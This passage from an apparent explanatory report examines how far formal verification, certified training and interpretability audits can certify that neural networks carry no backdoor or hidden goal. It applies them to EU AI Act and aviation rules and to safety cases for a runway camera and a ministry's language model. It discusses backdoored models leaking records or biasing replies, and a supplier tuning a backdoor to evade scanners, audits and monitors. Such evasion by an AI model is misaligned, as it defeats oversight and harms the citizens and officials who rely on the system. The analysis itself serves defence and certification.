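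These estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation, but varied more from token to token and were sometimes far too low. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better in the one- and four-layer models, and the two methods were nearly tied in the two-layer model. Activation extrapolation did better when underestimates counted much more than overestimates. A certifier would probably prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate, but that tendency does not guarantee an upper limit.

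ARC has since turned to simpler networks to develop estimates that use no samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain networks with random weights and inputs. Their method passes an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer, whereas bound propagation passes a range of values. The distribution is described by its averages, correlations and finer corrections.

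In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method's squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computation. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer. Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the best version of the method reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

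However, the theorem limits the average error over random weights, and an attacker does not choose weights at random. The post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder next step.

The broader conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the *matching sampling principle*. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes it as the claim that some method based on a network's mechanism should do at least as well as random sampling for any computing budget, if it receives suitable advice about the network. To find a rare trigger, the estimator would have to do much better than random sampling on exactly the networks where an attacker has hidden something.

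### Flagging outputs with unusual causes

ARC has also proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which monitors a model in use and flags outputs with unusual internal causes. For example, a tampered sign classifier might normally answer "speed limit" because it detects a number on the sign. If it gives the same answer because of a yellow square, the method is meant to flag it, even though the output looks ordinary.

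The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes how this could work. Researchers first look for a formal explanation of why the model does well on a trusted set of inputs. The explanation relies on certain features, such as the product of three activations, and a monitor then checks whether those features take unusual values on a new input. Looking for unusual activations directly is simpler, but it doesn't distinguish differences that affect the output from those that don't.

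This approach doesn't require the auditor to know the trigger or explain the backdoor in advance, but it requires a precise definition of an explanation. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that ARC did not yet have an adequate one. Later work on formal rules for such estimates, which *Research update* summarises, ran into difficulties even with small, simple sets of arguments. ARC's current plan lists anomaly detection as optional.

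The forum post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a problem for any estimate based on explanations. A hidden goal may contribute nothing to a model's performance in training, so a short explanation of that performance can leave it out. The method would have to explain the hidden goal without also explaining countless irrelevant details. In a 2026 comment, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the organisation had much clearer answers to most of these questions than a year earlier.

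### What Certified Circuits certify

A *circuit* is a part of a network that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. They usually find it by running a search algorithm on a set of examples, but changing a few examples can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guarantees stability under such changes.

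The method runs the search 1,000 times, each time deleting every example with probability p. It includes a neuron or connection if the search almost always selects it, excludes it if the search almost never does, and otherwise makes no certified decision and leaves it out. If τ is the required level of agreement, adding, removing or replacing up to r examples cannot change a certified decision, where:

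r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. For images, Anani and colleagues mostly used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives a radius of r = 1. They also report radii of up to 59. At the same τ, a radius of 59 would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, so the set of examples would have to be large.

The certificate covers which neurons and connections are selected, not how the model behaves. Suppose an auditor looks for the stop-sign circuit in the tampered *BadNets* classifier using 100 ordinary photographs. The neurons that respond to the yellow square would rarely be active, so the method might certify that they do not belong to the circuit. With r = 1, that decision would stay the same even if the auditor added one photograph with a yellow square, so the certificate would be valid even though the backdoor still worked.

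Certified circuits can also behave very differently from the full network. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, though each circuit had the easier task of recognising only images of its own class. The circuits were smaller and more accurate than ordinary circuits, and they may still be useful for studying how a network represents a class. But Anani and colleagues warn against treating them as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

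*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a guarantee closer to what a certifier needs. It uses neural network verifiers to prove that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. If the region contained a trigger that affected the model but not the circuit, the proof would fail. But as with any robustness proof, this would expose the trigger only if the auditor had chosen a region that contains it. Anani and colleagues add that the method is limited to small models and data sets because it relies on exact verifiers.

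### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose specifying the harm that an AI system must not cause. Their framework has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model.

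A proof that covers every input would avoid the need to guess a backdoor's trigger. If it shows that a controller never lets a tank exceed a certain pressure, then no backdoor or hidden goal can make the controller do so, as long as the model of the tank is right. An engineer could also place a simple, verified program between the network and the valves to block unsafe commands. The proof would then be about that program, so no one would need to explain the network.

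Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. A guarantee is only as reliable as the world model and measurements it relies on. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a far more precise model of the human body than anyone has.

The objection is weaker for narrow requirements such as the tank's pressure limit, because engineers understand pressure tanks well. For a general assistant, even a perfect world model would not settle which effects to forbid.

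## Which certification demands can each approach meet?

The European Union's AI Act does not require proof that a network has no backdoor, and neither do the main technical standards or recent official requests in the United States. Most require reasonable precautions or tests. A buyer who wants a firmer guarantee has to specify it first, then find out which methods can provide it.

### What laws and standards require

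Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to a European rule on backdoors. It applies to *high-risk* systems, which include safety components of certain products and systems for sensitive purposes, such as deciding who receives public benefits. The official text (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. A developer could probably meet this duty to take reasonable precautions by checking where the data came from and scanning the model for triggers, without proving anything about the network.

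The only figures Article 15 requires developers to declare are for accuracy, and the tampered sign classifier in *BadNets* was almost as accurate as the clean one. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which does not obviously include a developer who plants a backdoor in its own product.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive purposes and on 2 August 2028 for safety components. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Lawmakers said they amended the Act partly because the technical standards that are supposed to show developers how to comply were late. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence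 Act* (2025), identify shortcomings in Article 15 and hope their analysis will inform the standards and benchmarks.

For most sensitive purposes, developers assess their own systems. The only sensitive purposes on the European Union's new list of categories for outside assessors are biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, can order a company to give access to its system and can appoint independent experts.

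A developer who wants to prove robustness can follow a voluntary international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Part 2 covers formal methods, which can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. To prove that outputs stay the same, developers have to state the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property they expect to hold. They might prove that a classifier still recognises a car when someone rotates the picture by up to five degrees. ISO/IEC warns that this guarantee does not extend to other pictures. The standard describes four kinds of property, and the absence of a trigger is not among them, although the list is open to additions. A network with a backdoor could still be proved locally robust and certified under this standard.

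Aviation has more detailed plans. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) expects evidence that an AI system works safely within a declared range of operating conditions. This evidence includes verification, robustness testing, checks on the training data and monitoring in service, and the amount depends on the risk. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would incorporate these specifications into the rules for each area of aviation.

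EASA's framework allows for proofs. One of its main ideas is *learning assurance*, evidence that the training process and the trained network are sound. In EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace investigated how formal methods could supply some of that evidence. They applied the methods to EASA's objectives on stability, which concern how much small changes in the training data alter the trained network, and how much small changes in the input alter its output. Hidden behaviour is a harder problem. A 2021 NASA presentation lists the lack of any guarantee against "unintended function" among the main challenges for EASA's first guidelines.

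Older certification standards, such as EN 50128 for railway software and Common Criteria for security, usually rely on source code that an inspector can compare with a specification, according to Logical Hacking, the website of a group that develops verification methods. A trained network has no equivalent readable description of its behaviour.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) assigns the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to assess foreign rivals' AI systems for vulnerabilities, including possible backdoors. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published that September, measured their performance and cost, how easily attackers could hijack them or get around their safety rules, and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. These tests measure behaviour, and a model with a backdoor could pass them.

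Illinois SB 315 requires independent audits, but independent auditors have the same methods as anyone else and can't honestly sign a stronger claim than those methods support.

### Eight demands and three approaches

The table shows how far each approach can meet eight demands that a buyer or regulator might make. "Certified training" means methods that use voting or noise to limit the effect of poisoned data.

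| Demand | Formal verification | Certified training | Interpretability audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger of a stated form works on stated inputs | Yes, for small image classifiers. Proofs cover every three-by-three patch at a fixed position. | No. Honestly trained networks can have such triggers too. | No. An audit can find a trigger, but an unsuccessful search proves nothing. |
| Predictions survive a stated number of poisoned records | No. The finished weights do not show what other data would have produced. | Yes, one input at a time. Half of the test photographs survived nine changes in the best CIFAR-10 result. | No. The auditor sees one trained model, not the models that other data would have produced. |
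| No trigger of any form works | Only if someone can write down the acceptable outputs, such as a pressure limit. | Partly. It covers any trigger that depends on a limited number of poisoned records. | No. Searches rely on assumptions about the trigger, and some backdoors are provably undetectable. |
| The model has no hidden goal | No. Nobody has an accepted formal definition. | No. The developer or the honest data could be the source of the goal. | Partly. Audits have found planted goals, but the best AuditBench tool succeeded in only 58% of runs. |
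| The developer trained the model as declared | No. Different training runs can produce the same weights. | Only with extra checks, which researchers have tested on fine-tuning of small models. | Weakly. Comparison with reference models can raise suspicion, but a careful cheat may pass. |
| The deployed model is the one assessed | Only with a hash of the weights and the same arithmetic. | Only with hashes of all the voting models and the voting program. | Only with a hash, and with the same prompts and tools. |
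| The remaining risk is below a stated probability | Yes, but only for violations of the specification. | Partly. Noise-based certificates have a stated error rate, but it applies to individual predictions. | No. The result depends on a guessed starting risk and on detection rates for planted behaviour. |
| Anyone can repeat the examination, and its error rates are known | Mostly. Others can rerun the tool, but some tools have approved networks wrongly. | Yes. Others can rerun the models and recount the votes. | Partly. AI auditors can repeat an audit, but their error rates on natural behaviour are unknown. |

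A demand for protection against poisoned records must specify how many, and that number depends on how the developer gets the data. Suppose 100 photographers each supply 500 of the 50,000 pictures in a training set. One dishonest photographer could poison 500 pictures, far more than the nine in the table. The developer could assign all of each photographer's pictures to the same voting model. Each dishonest photographer could then change only one vote, and the certificate would cover a number of dishonest photographers rather than a number of poisoned pictures. However, each model would learn from only a few photographers, which could reduce accuracy.

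A stated probability needs careful wording too, because a method's error rate is different from the chance that an approved network is bad. Suppose that 5% of networks have a certain kind of trigger, and that a verifier approves 1% of these and half of the others. The chance that an approved network has a trigger is then:

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.1%

If the verifier runs separate checks for ten target classes and its error rate rises to 10%, the result is about 1%. A contract that requires "99% confidence" should therefore state whether the 99% applies to each check, the whole examination or the approved network.

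To make an audit repeatable, the contract must also specify the tools, the number of runs and how to combine their results. Otherwise a developer could keep rerunning an AI auditor that often misses problems until it produces a clean report, and submit only that report.

### A small vision network in an aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer might want a small network to examine pictures from a fixed camera and tell the pilot whether the runway ahead is clear. EASA classifies such a system as level 1 because it assists a person. A system that also braked automatically under the pilot's supervision would be level 2.

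Under the AI Act, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and the European Union excludes systems that only assist the user. A runway warning would probably still qualify, since it is meant to prevent collisions. But Article 15 would apply to the aircraft indirectly, through aviation rules that must take the Act's requirements into account.

The fixed camera makes the demand easier to write. A sticker on the camera's cover appears in the same place in every picture, so it fits the definition Pham and Sun use in their proofs. A mark painted on the runway would need a different specification because its image grows and changes shape as the aircraft approaches.

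A threshold of 90% would be too lenient here, because a sticker that hid one obstacle in five would be dangerous. The statistical method could require thousands of proofs to rule out such weak triggers. The manufacturer could instead use the verifier to try to prove, for each test picture that shows an obstacle, that no sticker of the stated size makes the network report a clear runway. If this succeeded for 1,000 pictures, it would rule out even a sticker that works on only one of them.

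Many ordinary networks would fail this stricter test, since a patch can often fool a network on a single image. The manufacturer could train the network to resist patches, or add a second camera and report a clear runway only when both pictures appear clear. An attacker would then have to tamper with both covers. But if both cameras used the same backdoored network, the same sticker design could work on both.

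Voting would be a poor way to protect the training data. The vote of 50 models was only 89% accurate in the experiments on German traffic signs, far too low for a runway warning. The manufacturer would do better to collect its own pictures and inspect them. It also controls the aircraft's hardware, so it can specify the chip and the order of the arithmetic, and include rounding in the proof. An audit could search for triggers that the proof does not cover, such as larger stickers or tints.

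The manufacturer could then sign a statement such as "On these 1,000 pictures, no change inside a three-by-three-pixel area at any of the listed positions makes this program report a clear runway when it runs on this chip." That would meet the first demand in the table, but it would not show that the network has no other trigger or that it recognises every obstacle. EASA suggests that authorities also check whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and rare conditions.

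The work such proofs require is easier to justify for an aircraft than for most products. Because certification takes so much computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it for safety-critical and security-critical uses and suggest diagnostic methods that need less of it elsewhere. Their review covers proofs about individual decisions but not poisoned training data.

### A language model bought by a ministry

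Suppose a ministry wants to use a language model with 70 billion weights to summarise letters from citizens and draft replies. A supplier has downloaded the model's public weights and fine-tuned them. The original developer has not published the training data.

Formal verification offers very little here, because the model is far too large and nobody has a formal definition of a correct reply. Certified training could cover at most the supplier's fine-tuning data, so it would not rule out a backdoor already in the downloaded model.

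If the ministry is in the EU and uses the model to help decide who receives benefits, the system is probably high-risk. Article 15's reference to attacks on pre-trained components then fits the downloaded weights well. But the supplier would assess its own system and decide which precautions are appropriate for a model whose origins it can't fully check. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and pre-trained models it relies on, which is why the IARPA programme concentrated on inspecting finished models.

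The ministry can almost completely meet the demand to confirm that it is running the system the auditor examined. It can check this with hashes of the weights, prompts, software and search index, and repeat the audit when any of them changes.

An auditor can scan for triggers, although Microsoft tested its scanner only on much smaller models. If the supplier also provides the original model's weights, the auditor can look for anything the supplier added, but not for a backdoor from the original developer.

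For topics that worry the ministry, ordinary testing is the clearest method. Suppose it wants to detect an increase in flawed answers as large as the one CrowdStrike found, from 19% to 27.2%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection), the number of answers needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / (0.272 − 0.19)² ≈ 410

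The ministry would therefore compare 410 answers that mention the topic with 410 that do not. If it tested 100 topics this way, it could expect about five false alarms from a model with no hidden behaviour. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the 100 topics at about 5%, it would need roughly 980 answers per group. An automated tester can produce that many, but the ministry would learn nothing about topics that are not on its list.

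A certifier could honestly tell the ministry that it is running a particular file and that named tests on named topics found nothing, and could state how often those tests detected planted backdoors. No certifier could honestly say that the model has no backdoor or hidden goal.

The ministry can reduce the possible damage without knowing whether the model is safe. It can run the model on computers without internet access, give it only the letter it is working on, and require an official to approve every reply. A short conventional program can enforce the first two limits, and engineers know how to inspect such programs or even prove them correct. These limits would stop the model from sending citizens' records to an outsider, but it could still write slightly worse replies to people from one region, and the officials might never notice.

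### Combining evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides one main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. This lets a certifier use methods that are too weak on their own, as long as each method's contribution is stated.

For the ministry, the main claim might be that the chance of a hidden behaviour leaking citizens' records is below one in 1,000. The argument could have four parts:

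1. The ministry runs the weights that the auditor examined. The evidence is a hash.
2. The model probably has no hidden behaviour. Starting from a 5% risk, a clean audit with the detection rate of AuditBench's best tool leaves 2.3%, if it wrongly flags 5% of clean models.
3. If the model tries to leak records, the access limits usually stop it. Suppose they fail one time in 20.
4. If the limits fail, monitoring often detects the leak before it does serious harm. Suppose it misses half of these leaks.

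The estimated risk is then:

0.023 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0006

The risk is about one in 1,700, which is low enough to support the claim. The numbers for the access limits and the monitoring are invented, and a real safety case would need to support its numbers with tests. Putting numbers in the argument shows which ones matter. For example, if the access limits fail one time in five, the risk rises to about one in 430, which is too high to support the claim.

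The aircraft's safety case would instead combine a proof about stickers, ordinary tests for fog and glare, and a pilot who can see the runway. NASA (2024) lists the evidence needed to assure machine-learned components in aircraft, and a manufacturer could use that list to find missing parts of its safety case.

Anthropic's risk reports on its Claude models also combine several kinds of evidence, but they give the conclusion as a rating such as "very low" or "low". Such a rating can guide a company's own decisions, but a customer cannot compare it with a limit of one in 1,000. A certificate based on the rating would also need revision whenever the rating changed, as happened in September 2026.

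Guaranteed results are useful in a safety case because they reduce what the other evidence has to cover. If engineers prove that the ministry's software cannot open an internet connection, the auditor can spend less time on leaks and more on biased replies. But a safety case covers only the harms it lists, and a hidden behaviour may cause one that nobody thought to include.

### Can weak safeguards add up to a strong one?

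Reese and colleagues advise organisations to use several safeguards, because no single one is sufficient. They recommend choosing data carefully, checking where models come from, using filters while the model runs, applying ordinary cybersecurity and monitoring continuously. They also recommend that a specialised testing team or certification body examine models before anyone uses them in critical systems.

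The main objection is that several weak safeguards may fail together. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of hidden behaviours. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same behaviour only once in 1,000 cases. But suppose that 5% of hidden behaviours are subtle enough to escape all three, and that the other failures are unrelated. Each detector then misses about 5.3% of the remaining 95%, and the chance that all three miss is:

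0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%

This is 50 times the first estimate, although each detector is as good as before. Adding a fourth detector with the same weakness would hardly help. The calculation for the ministry has the same problem. If monitoring detects none of the leaks that get past the audit and the access limits, the estimated risk is about one in 870, and the safety case fails.

An attacker makes this more likely, because a supplier who knows which scanner, audit and monitor the ministry uses can adjust the backdoor until it escapes all of them. Gaps can also arise without an attacker, as with Anthropic's incomplete tests of its monitoring system.

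Supporters of layered safeguards can reply that not every layer has to be a detector. Keeping a computer off the internet blocks a leak however well the behaviour is hidden. Limits on access, physical barriers and proofs about simple programs don't depend on recognising the hidden behaviour either, so a backdoor designed to fool an auditor has no particular advantage against them. These measures can also fail, but usually for other reasons, such as an administrator connecting the wrong cable.

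Instead of assuming that joint failures are rare, certifiers can also test all the detectors on the same model organisms and count how often they all miss the planted behaviour. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 independent planted behaviours without a single joint miss, far more than the 14 in AuditBench.

The objection is much stronger for the ministry than for the aircraft. A sticker on the aircraft's camera does not affect the pilot's view of the runway. But if the ministry uses a second language model to check the first, both may have been trained on the same web pages, so the same 250 poisoned documents could have planted a backdoor in each.
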